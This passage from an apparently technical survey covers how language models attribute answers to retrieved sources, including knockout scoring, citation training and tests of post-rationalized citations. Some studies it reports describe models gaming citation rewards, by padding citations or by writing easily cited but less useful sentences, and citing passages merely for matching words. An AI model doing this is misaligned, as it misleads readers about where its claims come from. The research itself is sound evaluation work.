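They tested these techniques on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. Together, the techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring the sources took about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer. The estimates were also closer to the large model's true leave-one-out scores than those from earlier methods.

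But this means AttriBoT approximates a score that misses redundant sources. Scoring paragraphs first also relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97, but if P1 and P2 were in one paragraph, its score for c1 would be 1.50 and the sum for its sentences would be 0.02. The program would correctly keep the paragraph but then find no high-scoring sentences in it. A small model may also have learned fewer facts in training, which could make it depend on passages that the large model doesn't need.

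AT2, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoids removing anything from new answers. A model has many components called attention heads, each of which gives a weight to every earlier token when the model writes the next one. Averaging these weights is an unreliable guide to influence because some heads track the relevant evidence and others do not. AT2 learns how much to trust each head:

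- **Score of a passage** = the sum, over all heads, of θ × the attention that head pays to the passage

AT2 learns a number θ for each head, once per model. The researchers took 2,000 training examples, made 32 random ablations of each, and adjusted the numbers until the scores predicted the effects of the ablations. This took about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per answer, so it would use the same amount after about 2,000 answers. Once AT2 was trained, scoring an answer with Llama-3.1-8B took less than half as long as a single run.

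On four datasets of questions and summaries, AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer with many ablations. It did almost equally well whether it learned from examples of the same task or from a general collection of instructions. It can also trace an answer back to a model's intermediate reasoning. However, it needs access to the model's internal attention weights, and it gives each passage one score and adds the scores together, so it can't represent redundancy any better than ContextCite.

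Trinh and colleagues found that the choice of test affects which method looks best. On all three datasets with Qwen3-8B, removing the sentence that AttriBoT ranked first caused a larger drop than removing ContextCite's top choice, but ContextCite had the higher LDS. They point out that each test resembles the method it favours, since the top-1 drop is almost the same calculation as leave-one-out and the LDS rewards the linear predictions that ContextCite makes.

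### Redundant and joint evidence

Claims that need several passages together produce a different pattern of scores. Suppose the user had asked only how long after the bridge's closure the council approved the repairs and how much they would cost. The first thing the model writes is then c3, which needs both P2 and P3. Let the probability of c3 be 0.80 with both passages and 0.10 if either or both are missing (both figures are invented). The table compares c3 with c1.

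| Score | c1: either P1 or P2 is enough | c3: needs both P2 and P3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.00 and 0.02 | 2.08 and 2.08 |
| Joint drop | 1.50 | 2.08 |
| Shapley values | 0.74 and 0.76 | 1.04 and 1.04 |
| Interaction | −1.48 | +2.08 |

Leave-one-out gives the passages no credit for c1 and counts the same drop twice for c3. The Shapley values add up correctly, but they split the credit almost evenly in both cases, so they don't show whether the passages are alternatives or work together.

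The last row does show this. An interaction is the joint effect of two passages minus the sum of the effects each has without the other. For c1 that is 1.50 − (1.48 + 1.50) = −1.48, and for c3 it is 2.08 − (0 + 0) = 2.08. *ProxySPEX* (2025) calls a negative interaction redundant and a positive one synergistic. In the database notation, a redundant interaction corresponds to a sum of passages and a synergistic one to a product.

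Measuring interactions helps in practice. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method for finding groups of passages that interact strongly. On questions that need at most three sentences, it recovered more of the groups that people had labelled than other interaction methods did. But these labels show which sentences support the answer, so they are only indirect evidence of what influenced the model. ProxySPEX found more influential inputs than a LASSO fit, using 8n log₂ n ablations for *n* passages. For a HotpotQA question with 42 sentences, that is about 1,800 runs, compared with 32 for ContextCite.

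In the original Harlow Bridge answer, a knockout test of c3 could miss P2 for a different reason. The bridge's 2019 closing date appears in the answer before "two years later". The test keeps those earlier words, so the model can subtract 2019 from 2021 even after the program removes P2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age comes from the context indirectly, through the previous sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for it.

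*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often redundancy affects knockout tests on long documents with charts and tables. A report may give the same figure in a chart, the surrounding text and the summary, but benchmarks often mark only one of these as the source. For 19.5% of questions in the main sample from one benchmark, a needed fact also appeared elsewhere in the document.

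They took questions that models answered correctly and hid either the marked source or every known copy. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Model | Answers tested | Marked source hidden | Every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

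Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers survived the first test but failed the second. A single knockout would have suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. For comparison, when a fact appeared in only one place, 11% to 33% of answers survived hiding it.

The samples are small, and the list of copies is incomplete. A language model searched for the copies, but in each benchmark, human reviewers found copies for 2 of 15 questions that it had labelled as having none. Missed copies, memory or clues elsewhere in the document could explain some of the answers that survived the second test. Software that automatically searched for copies closed 78% of the gap between hiding one source and hiding all the known ones.

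Removing every copy of a fact shows that the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show this if each copy is enough on its own. For c1, the joint knockout shows that the model needs P1 or P2. The Shapley values of 0.74 and 0.76 don't mean that it relied slightly more on P2.

### When the model already knows the fact

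A fact the model memorized in training acts like an extra copy that removing passages can't delete. Suppose the model had learned the Harlow Bridge's opening year in training, so that c1 still has a probability of 0.85 without P1 and P2. The joint drop would be only ln(0.90 ÷ 0.85) = 0.06, whether the model had read the year in P1 or ignored both passages.

Trinh and colleagues tested how a model's memory affects influence scores by comparing the scores before and after teaching models facts. They further trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context combined three passages from the training texts with three from texts held back from training.

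The researchers scored the passages with four methods. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM use the probability of the model's answer, while TokenShapley uses the model's internal representations. The researchers then compared each method's rankings before and after training, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Scores from the three probability-based methods tended to fall after training, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

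The researchers also tested whether they could use the scores to identify which passages the model had learned. They looked only at questions that the model could answer without any context after training but not before. A rule then labelled each passage as learned or new according to its score. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues count the unstable rankings as a failure, because a passage supports the answer just as well after the model has learned what the passage says. That is reasonable if the score is meant to identify useful evidence. But if influence means how much a passage changed the output, the score should fall once the model can answer without the passage. Further training may also have changed the rankings for reasons unrelated to the facts the model learned.

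The labelling test is more worrying, although the methods were not designed for it and the researchers had to add the rule themselves. A low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it contains. A program that discards low-scoring passages could therefore throw away evidence a reader needs to check the answer. The same ambiguity could affect training methods that reward a model for citing passages whose removal changes its output.

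Abbas and colleagues found a similar weakness with ordinary questions. Their test with altered passages had already shown which claims came from memory, so they measured how well knockout scores matched those results, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six small models. ContextCite, with 64 ablations per claim, scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on.

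Their explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between them. If the model can still produce the same value from memory or another passage, its probability barely falls, wherever the value originally came from.

Removing the whole context and looking only at the disputed token, such as the year, worked better, averaging 0.79. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, a signal of this kind scored 0.78 over all claims but only 0.65 on claims the model could already make without any passages, so it is better at detecting whether the model already knows a claim than whether it used the passages.

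A small drop doesn't show that the model ignored a passage, either. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether an answer came from memory or the context. When either would have been enough, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Nobody can confirm these attributions directly, but they suggest that models often use passages even when they could answer from memory, which knockout tests would tend to miss.

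### Side effects of deleting text

Deleting a passage can change the output even if the passage contained no evidence for the claim, because the deletion may alter the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. A claim about Charlie's visits to San Francisco would then become less likely, and the sentence about New York would get credit for the claim.

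Irrelevant text can also distract the model. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer HotpotQA questions again using only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores, its answers improved. The removed sentences had therefore made the answers worse without being evidence for them. A knockout test measures such effects along with the effects of evidence.

Removing a passage may also change how the model words a claim without changing the claim itself. Without P1, the model might become more likely to write "has been open since 1931", the wording in P2, and less likely to write "opened in 1931". That drop in probability would look like a loss of evidence.

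Replacing a passage with a placeholder, or hiding it from the model's attention as AT2 does during training, disturbs the rest of the text less than deleting it. But either method can still leave a pronoun without the noun it refers to. To prevent this, the program could remove linked sentences together or rewrite each one to stand alone before the test.

It also helps to remove a passage that shouldn't matter, to estimate the background noise. P3 has no information about when the bridge opened. If removing P3 lowered the log-probability of c1 by 0.02, the drop of 0.02 for P2 would be no larger than the noise. The joint drop of 1.50 would still be much larger than the noise.

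### Testing without token probabilities

The most capable commercial models often return only text, so outsiders can't calculate a drop in log-probability. They can still remove passages, ask the question several times and count how often the claim appears. A person or a support checker has to identify the claim in each answer, because its wording may change.

Counting is much less sensitive. If c1 appeared in 90% of answers with all the passages and 20% without P1 and P2, ten answers from each condition would usually be enough to see the difference. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 from each.

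Trinh and colleagues use a version of this for whole sets of questions with known answers. They measure a model's accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the top-ranked passages and with everything except those passages. Two scores follow:

- **Utility** = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with no context) ÷ (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)
- **Removal impact** = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top passages) ÷ (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

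With Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a utility of 1.00 and a removal impact of 0.44. Alone, they recovered everything the full context added, but removing them lost less than half of it, so the other passages must have contained much of the same information. The ranking can come from any source, including the model's own citations. The scores are averages, so they don't show what influenced any one claim.

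Some services round the probabilities they return. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. Brom found that testing every combination of inputs could detect redundant evidence even when the service rounded to two decimal places, but no method gave a reliable margin of error for the effect of a single word.

An open model could also calculate the probability of the commercial model's answer, much as AttriBoT uses a small model in place of a large one. But AttriBoT's results are for models from the same family. A model from another developer may have learned different facts, and its scores would describe its own dependence on the passages rather than the commercial model's.

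Changing a fact can reveal more than deleting it, and the test requires only the text of the answer. To test c1, a researcher could change 1931 to 1934 in both P1 and P2. An answer of 1934 would show that the model followed the passages, while 1931 would point to memory. The researcher would have to replace every instance of the old date, because Abbas and colleagues found that leaving the old value in passage titles roughly doubled the number of claims they traced to memory.

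The researcher could also give P1 and P2 different years to see which year appears in the model's answer. But the original passages agreed, and the model may behave differently when the dates conflict.

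## Making the model cite as it writes

Matching and knockout tests both trace an answer after the model has finished it. Most products have the model supply citations itself, which takes little extra work and shows readers the sources immediately. The order in which the system finds the evidence, writes the claim and attaches the citation determines what the citation guarantees.

| Method | Order of steps | Guaranteed by design |
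|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to cite | Claim, then marker | Nothing |
| Adding citations afterwards | Whole answer, then a search for sources | Each citation points to a real passage, if software picks from a fixed set |
| Training the model to cite | Claim, then marker | Nothing |
| Choosing evidence first | Evidence, then claim | Every sentence links to real source text |
| Checking or extracting quotations | Claim, then quotation | The quoted words are in the source |

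### Citing during or after writing

To prompt for citations, a developer numbers the passages and tells the model to put a passage number in brackets after each claim. The model generates these numbers by predicting the next token, as it does the rest of its text. It can leave a citation out, cite a number that doesn't exist or cite the wrong passage, as the Harlow Bridge answer does with [4].

Even with this method, the model writes the claim before the citation. It has already written that the bridge opened in 1931 when it adds "[1]" after c1, so post-rationalization is still possible.

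A model can also answer correctly but cite too little. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another dates a coup in Kinshasa to 28 March 2004. If the model gives the right date but cites only the second document, the reader cannot confirm from the citation that Kinshasa is the capital.

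They isolated this kind of failure by scoring citations only on questions each model had answered correctly. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 always cited it. When the answer depended on two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of them, Llama-3.3-70B 49.1% and Qwen3-1.7B 40.9%. Their embedding search found 70.4% of the documents needed for the same questions. So a strong model can cite its sources more completely than a later search can find them, while a weaker model may do worse than the search.

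Saxena and colleagues compared four methods that cite during writing with four that cite afterwards. All but one ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their main results. Coverage here is the share of citations on a prepared list that appear in the response, and correctness is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Dataset | Coverage, during | Coverage, after | Correctness, during | Correctness, after |
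|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

They conclude that citing afterwards finds more of the expected sources and that citing during writing is more precise. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing for strict checks of single claims. But this trade-off is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures.

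The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile. If a system finds only 27% of the expected citations, its F1 can't exceed 43%, even with perfect precision. The 94% correctness figure must therefore be based on a different set of claims, perhaps one that excludes those the model left uncited.

The methods differed in more than timing. The most advanced method for citing during writing prompted the model to reason step by step, while its counterpart repeatedly retrieved evidence and checked it. Retrieval mattered at least as much as timing. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citing during writing from 27% to 77%.

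Two annotators found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses when citations were added afterwards and in 69% when the model cited as it wrote. They also found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of responses, respectively. These averages include methods without retrieval, where a model citing from memory can invent a source just as easily after writing as during it.

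### Rewarding citations with knockout tests

Training can make good citations more likely. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn the knockout test into a reward. A good citation, on their view, should be necessary, so that removing the cited text makes the statement less likely. It should also be sufficient, so that the statement stays likely when the cited text is all the model has. They score the two properties separately:

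- **Necessity** = ln p(statement | full context) − ln p(statement | context without the cited text)
- **Sufficiency** = ln p(statement | cited text only) − ln p(statement | full context)

Necessity is a leave-one-out score for all the cited sentences together. When the two scores are added, the terms for the full context cancel:

- **Reward** = ln p(statement | cited text only) − ln p(statement | context without the cited text)

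The table applies this reward to possible citations for c1 and c3, using the invented probabilities from the knockout tests and assuming that the other passages don't affect either claim.

| Claim | Citation | Probability with cited text only | Probability without cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | [1] | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| c1 | [2] | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| c1 | [1][2] | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
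| c1 | [1][2][3][4] | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| c1 | [3] | 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.50 |
| c3 | [3] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| c3 | [2][3] | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |

The reward rejects P3 as a source for c1 and scores the complete citation for c3 above a partial one. But citing P1 alone for c1 earns almost nothing, even though P1 fully supports the claim, because P2 is a copy of P1 and keeps the claim likely when P1 is removed. The model earns the full reward only if it cites both. Citing all four passages earns just as much, so the formula doesn't discourage padding unless the extra text distracts the model.

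The signal is also weak when the model has memorized c1, because every citation then gets a reward near zero and training would barely distinguish good citations from bad ones.

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite sentences by number. For each statement in an answer, the program samples ten possible citations, discards most of those longer than 384 tokens and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the answer's wording. To avoid this extra work on every new answer, they then trained the model on answers to 2,000 questions. Each training pair contained the same answer with its original citations and with the higher-reward ones, and the model was trained to prefer the higher-reward version.

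On LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement, the average citation F1 was:

| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| With the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| After training | 77.9 |
| After training, with the best of ten | 79.1 |

ContextCite scored 68.9 on the related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even with 256 ablations per answer. The training barely changed the quality of the answers.

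Padding did become a problem. The highest-reward citations were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on them learned to cite more text. Its precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9 to 62.9. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations, so that length no longer indicated which citation was better. Precision then rose to 82.3. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 brought the problem back. The average citation grew from 106 to 195 tokens, and most of the gain in F1 disappeared.

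The reward needs no human labels, but LongCite-8B had already learned from citations that a commercial model wrote. When the researchers replaced those with citations from ContextCite, the final F1 was 71.5.

SelfCite rewards a model for citing passages that influenced its answer, but the benchmark measures whether the cited passages support the claims. The higher scores suggest that the same passages often do both when the evidence is in a long document. The scores don't establish that the trained model cites the passages it used, although that was one of the method's aims.

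### Training a model to name the type of link

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to label its citations as it writes. After each sentence, the model lists one or more links, each with a document number, a sentence number and one of three types from TROVE: quotation, compression or inference.

They built a dataset of 22,634 questions with source documents and answers. GPT-4o proposed the links, and human reviewers corrected or removed bad examples. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the answers and links, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and learns from their scores:

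- **Reward** = α × similarity to the reference answer + β × F1 of the links

The constants α and β set the weight of each part. To calculate F1, the program pairs each reference sentence with the most similar sentence in the new answer and compares their links. A link counts only if the document, the sentence and the type all match.

GenProve's F1 for links was 51.2. The best of 14 other models, which were given only written instructions, was GLM-4.5 at 44.6. Most of GenProve's gain came from imitation, which raised Qwen3-8B from 32.5 to 50.5. Reinforcement learning added less than a point, but it raised the overall ratings that a language model gave the answers from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5.

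The similarity part of the reward was necessary. Without it, the F1 for links rose to 60.3, but a standard measure of the answers' word overlap with the reference answers fell from 42.2 to 24.6. The model had learned to write sentences that were easy to support with citations but answered the question less well.

The next table gives F1 by type of link.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
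|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that models can trace quotations fairly well but inferences poorly. The premises of an inference are probably harder to find because they may share few words with the conclusion. But GenProve did even worse on compression than on inference, and compression requires no reasoning beyond a paraphrase, so difficulty with reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

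Unclear boundaries between the types may account for some of the gap. In one example, the model and the reference cite the same two sentences for the price Elon Musk paid for Twitter, but one labels the links inference and the other compression, so the model gets no credit for finding the right sentences. GPT-4o, which proposed the labels here, had also confused these two types in TROVE. Quotations also make up about 59% of the dataset, so the model had more of them to learn from. When Wei and colleagues scored only the choice of document, GenProve's F1 was 92.4.

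Neither kind of training guarantees a correct citation. A well-formed link can still point to the wrong sentence or have the wrong type, and a separate program has to catch these errors.

### Choosing the evidence first

A system can also pick its evidence before it writes, an approach that *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) introduced. The system selects short stretches of the source documents, then writes sentences from them, and the selected text becomes the citation. These citations were far shorter than those of earlier systems and cut the time people needed to check facts by almost half, with little effect on accuracy.

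Stretches of text have a drawback when several documents report the same fact, because nothing records that they agree. The system that Guan built for summarising news therefore selects claims instead. It would process the Harlow Bridge passages in five steps:

1. **Extract claims.** A language model lists the claims with their supporting quotations, and software drops any claim whose quotation it can't find in the passage.
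2. **Group equivalent claims.** P1 and P2 both give the opening year, so those claims form one group, g1, with two sources. The closure in P2 becomes g2 and the council's decision in P3 becomes g3. P4's claim about the Marlow Bridge is worded much like g2, but the program merges claims only if each entails the other, so P4 gets its own group, g4.
3. **Select groups.** The program favours claims that are important, that their own quotations support and that add something new.
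4. **Write.** The model sees only the selected claims and must end every sentence with the labels of the groups it used. A sentence stating c3 should end with [g2, g3].
5. **Verify.** A support checker compares each sentence, and each fact in it, with the source text. The program tries to repair sentences that fail and deletes those it can't repair.

Every sentence is guaranteed to lead to a real place in a source, however badly the language models perform, because software stores the link from each group to its text and deletes any sentence without a usable label. But the source may not support the sentence, because the extractor may misread a passage or the program may merge claims that aren't equivalent. If it merged g2 with g4, a citation for the Harlow Bridge's closure would again lead to P4. Removing the entailment check from the second step lowered merging precision from 90% to 71%.

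The system had the highest citation precision in Guan's tests, at 84%. *Attribute First, then Generate* reached 76%, and a model that cited whole passages as it wrote reached 59%. Human annotators judged 255 claims from each system and found 89%, 82% and 68% of them fully supported, respectively.

Grouping helped most with facts that appear in several documents. For 450 such facts, Guan's system found 64% of the sources that people had marked, compared with 31% without grouping and 38% for *Attribute First, then Generate*. A crude alternative that always cited a second document found 57%, but only 55% of its citations were right, compared with 75% for Guan's system. Grouping equivalent claims finds alternative sources, such as P1 and P2 for c1. It helps less with c3, where P2 and P3 state different facts and the writer has to name both groups.

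Guan also tested the effect of choosing evidence before writing. A second version of the system used the same groups and the same writer, but wrote without labels and searched for matching groups afterwards. Its precision was 79%, close enough to the first version's 84% for Guan to conclude that most of the accuracy doesn't come from choosing evidence first. But the search found no adequate source for 11% of the sentences, and the second version cited fewer stretches of text per claim (1.3 instead of 1.8).

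This seems to contradict Saxena and colleagues, who found that adding citations after writing gave higher coverage. The results probably differ because Saxena's models could skip citations as they wrote, while Guan's system deletes any sentence without one. Coverage may therefore depend more on whether software enforces citation than on when the system cites.

Choosing evidence first also limits which passages can influence the wording, because the writer isn't given the claims that the program left out. The writer could still add a detail from parametric memory, such as "finished in 2023", and only the support checker could catch it. The model also predicts the labels as tokens, so it could write a sentence from one group and give it another group's label.

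The system costs about eight times as much to run as a single request to a model and takes about 65 seconds longer per summary. Compared with citations to whole passages, it saves readers 22 seconds on each claim they check, which makes up for the delay by the third claim. The extra expense has little benefit if nobody checks the claims.

### Requiring exact quotations

Software can search a source to confirm that it contains a quotation, but this doesn't show that the quotation supports the claim. Suppose the model cited c2 with the quotation "was closed in 2019 after cracks were found in its deck." Those words are in P4, so the quotation would pass this check, and a reader who saw only the quotation would assume it was about the Harlow Bridge.

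Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature of the company's Claude models in which software copies the quoted text. The developer supplies documents, and the software splits them into sentences or uses blocks the developer has defined. As the model writes, it refers to these units in a standard format. The software then replaces each reference with the source text and its location, given as a character range for plain text, pages for a PDF or block numbers for the developer's own blocks. If P4 were split into sentences, the citation would show the whole sentence, including the name "Marlow Bridge", so the reader could notice the mistake.

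The model can't misquote because it doesn't retype the quotation. In May 2026 Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. This doesn't guarantee that every claim will have a citation. A developer who asks for a list of values, for example, has to check that each one has a source, and asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none. The model also reads any title and background notes that the developer attaches, but it can't cite them.

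Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, its citation feature had higher precision and recall than prompting. Chuang and colleagues tested the feature in 2025 and found that their much smaller trained model performed nearly as well.

The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues shows that an exact quotation can fall well short of fully supporting a claim. The fourteen models had to copy the quotations themselves, and software checked the copies, allowing for small formatting differences and omissions marked with an ellipsis. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether the quotations supported each claim. The last column adds claims for which DeepSeek found the missing evidence elsewhere in the guideline sections the tested model had read.

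| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotations | Including evidence found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 never misquoted a guideline, but its quotations did not fully support 401 of its claims. Of these, 347 contained a detail that was missing from the quotations. In one, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the source.

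Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences contain more details to support. But it also scored lower on sentences of similar length, so length explains only part of the gap. Most models improved when the researchers changed the prompt to require support for every point in a claim, so many of the failures come from how much a model quotes, which a developer can influence. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand, and their agreement with the automatic judge was 0.86 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

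Smaller models also have trouble choosing what to quote. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, present FullCite, which requires a document number and an exact quotation after every claim. They compared three ways of enforcing this:

- **Prompting** relies on the model to follow instructions.
- **Constrained writing** blocks any token that would break the format or depart from the document's text while the model is quoting. If the model fails several times, the system declines to answer.
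- **Alignment** lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar text in the document it cited.

The table shows F1 for Qwen3-8B on general questions (ASQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and specialist questions (ExpertQA). Each cell gives the score for choosing the expected documents, then the score for choosing the expected text within them.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
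|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Constrained writing | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Alignment | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |

In every case, the model found the right document more reliably than the right text. This is partly because finding the document is easier. ASQA questions come with only 1.6 documents on average, so there are few wrong ones to choose, while a document contains many possible quotations. The scoring also compares each quotation with text that people or GPT-5.4 mini marked, so a good quotation from elsewhere in the document may count as a mistake.

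Constrained writing guarantees exact quotations, but on ASQA the system ran out of attempts and declined to answer about 40% of the time. On BioASQ, constraints helped the model choose better text but led it to choose worse documents. Alignment also produces exact quotations when it finds a close enough match, but the software may then show the reader words that the model didn't write.

None of these methods corrects a model's bias toward citing the documents that come first. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, but 81.8% of citations went to the first two. A model with this bias would often cite P1 and P2 for the Harlow Bridge and omit P3, the only passage that mentions the £4 million.

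## Whether models use the sources they cite

A post-rationalized citation looks the same as a faithful one in the finished answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested for post-rationalization by copying a few words from a model's answer into another passage, asking the question again and checking whether the model now cited that passage.

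### The planted-phrase experiment

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, and a search supplied five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers with citations, each attached to a phrase of about four tokens. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
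2. The researchers add the cited phrase to the end of another passage. In this example they chose one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now ends with the words "Carl Weathers".
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

In the *Rocky* example, the model cited passages 1 and 2 again and added the Nixon passage. Wallat and colleagues reason that irrelevant text shouldn't affect the citations if the answer stays the same. If the citations do change, the model is probably citing passages because they contain the right words.

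The table gives the results for the three kinds of passage they altered.

| Altered passage | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from an unrelated search | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The shares leave out cases where the phrase did not reappear, because there was then no matching citation to compare.

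The abstract of the 2025 version states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the 57% is a share of 476 planted phrases. The calculation leaves out the model's original citations. In the *Rocky* example, the test counts the new citation to the Nixon speech and doesn't assess passages 1 and 2. The figure is also the highest of the three, and it would fall to 39% if the discarded cases counted as failures to mislead the model. In their conclusion, Wallat and colleagues describe it more accurately as a share of "such insertions".

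The random passages may have received fewer citations partly because they came sixth in the context, after the five retrieved passages. Command R+ cited the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth.

A planted phrase can also turn a related passage into real evidence. If a researcher added "opened in 1931" to the end of P3, the passage would read "In 2021 the council approved £4 million to repair the Harlow Bridge opened in 1931", which supports c1 quite well. The same words at the end of P4 would describe the Marlow Bridge and support nothing in the answer.

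Wallat and colleagues checked for this in the 2025 version by giving the model only the altered passage. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, so most of the altered passages probably didn't contain enough to answer the question. But it produced the phrase in only about 30% to 40% of cases when given only passages it had originally cited. The check is therefore rough, because the model's answers were evidently sensitive to any change in the context.

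### A repeat with a control

Altering the context might change a model's citations even if the planted phrase has no effect. To find out, Khan and Bhuyan added a control to the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, published in September 2026. They ran the model on the same context without the planted phrase and subtracted:

- **Attributable rate** = share of altered passages cited with the phrase − share cited without it

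Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each sentence and planted them in another document. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

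For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original context, and the model then writes its original answer again because it always picks the most likely next token. For passages from unrelated questions, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the rate, and found that without a planted phrase the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. This low rate gives some reassurance about the 12% result for Command R+, which had no control.

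The table gives the attributable rates for uncited passages. The last three columns cover search agents, models that learn to run their own searches. All three agents started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
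| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The control without the planted phrase matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted how often Qwen2.5-7B cited such a passage anywhere in its new answer. The rate was 79% to 90% with the phrase, but it was 100% without the phrase because they had selected passages that already had a citation. The high raw rates therefore came from the selection and were not evidence of post-rationalization. On Natural Questions, for example, the model cited 58 of 69 passages with the phrase and all 69 without it, so the attributable rate was −15.9%.

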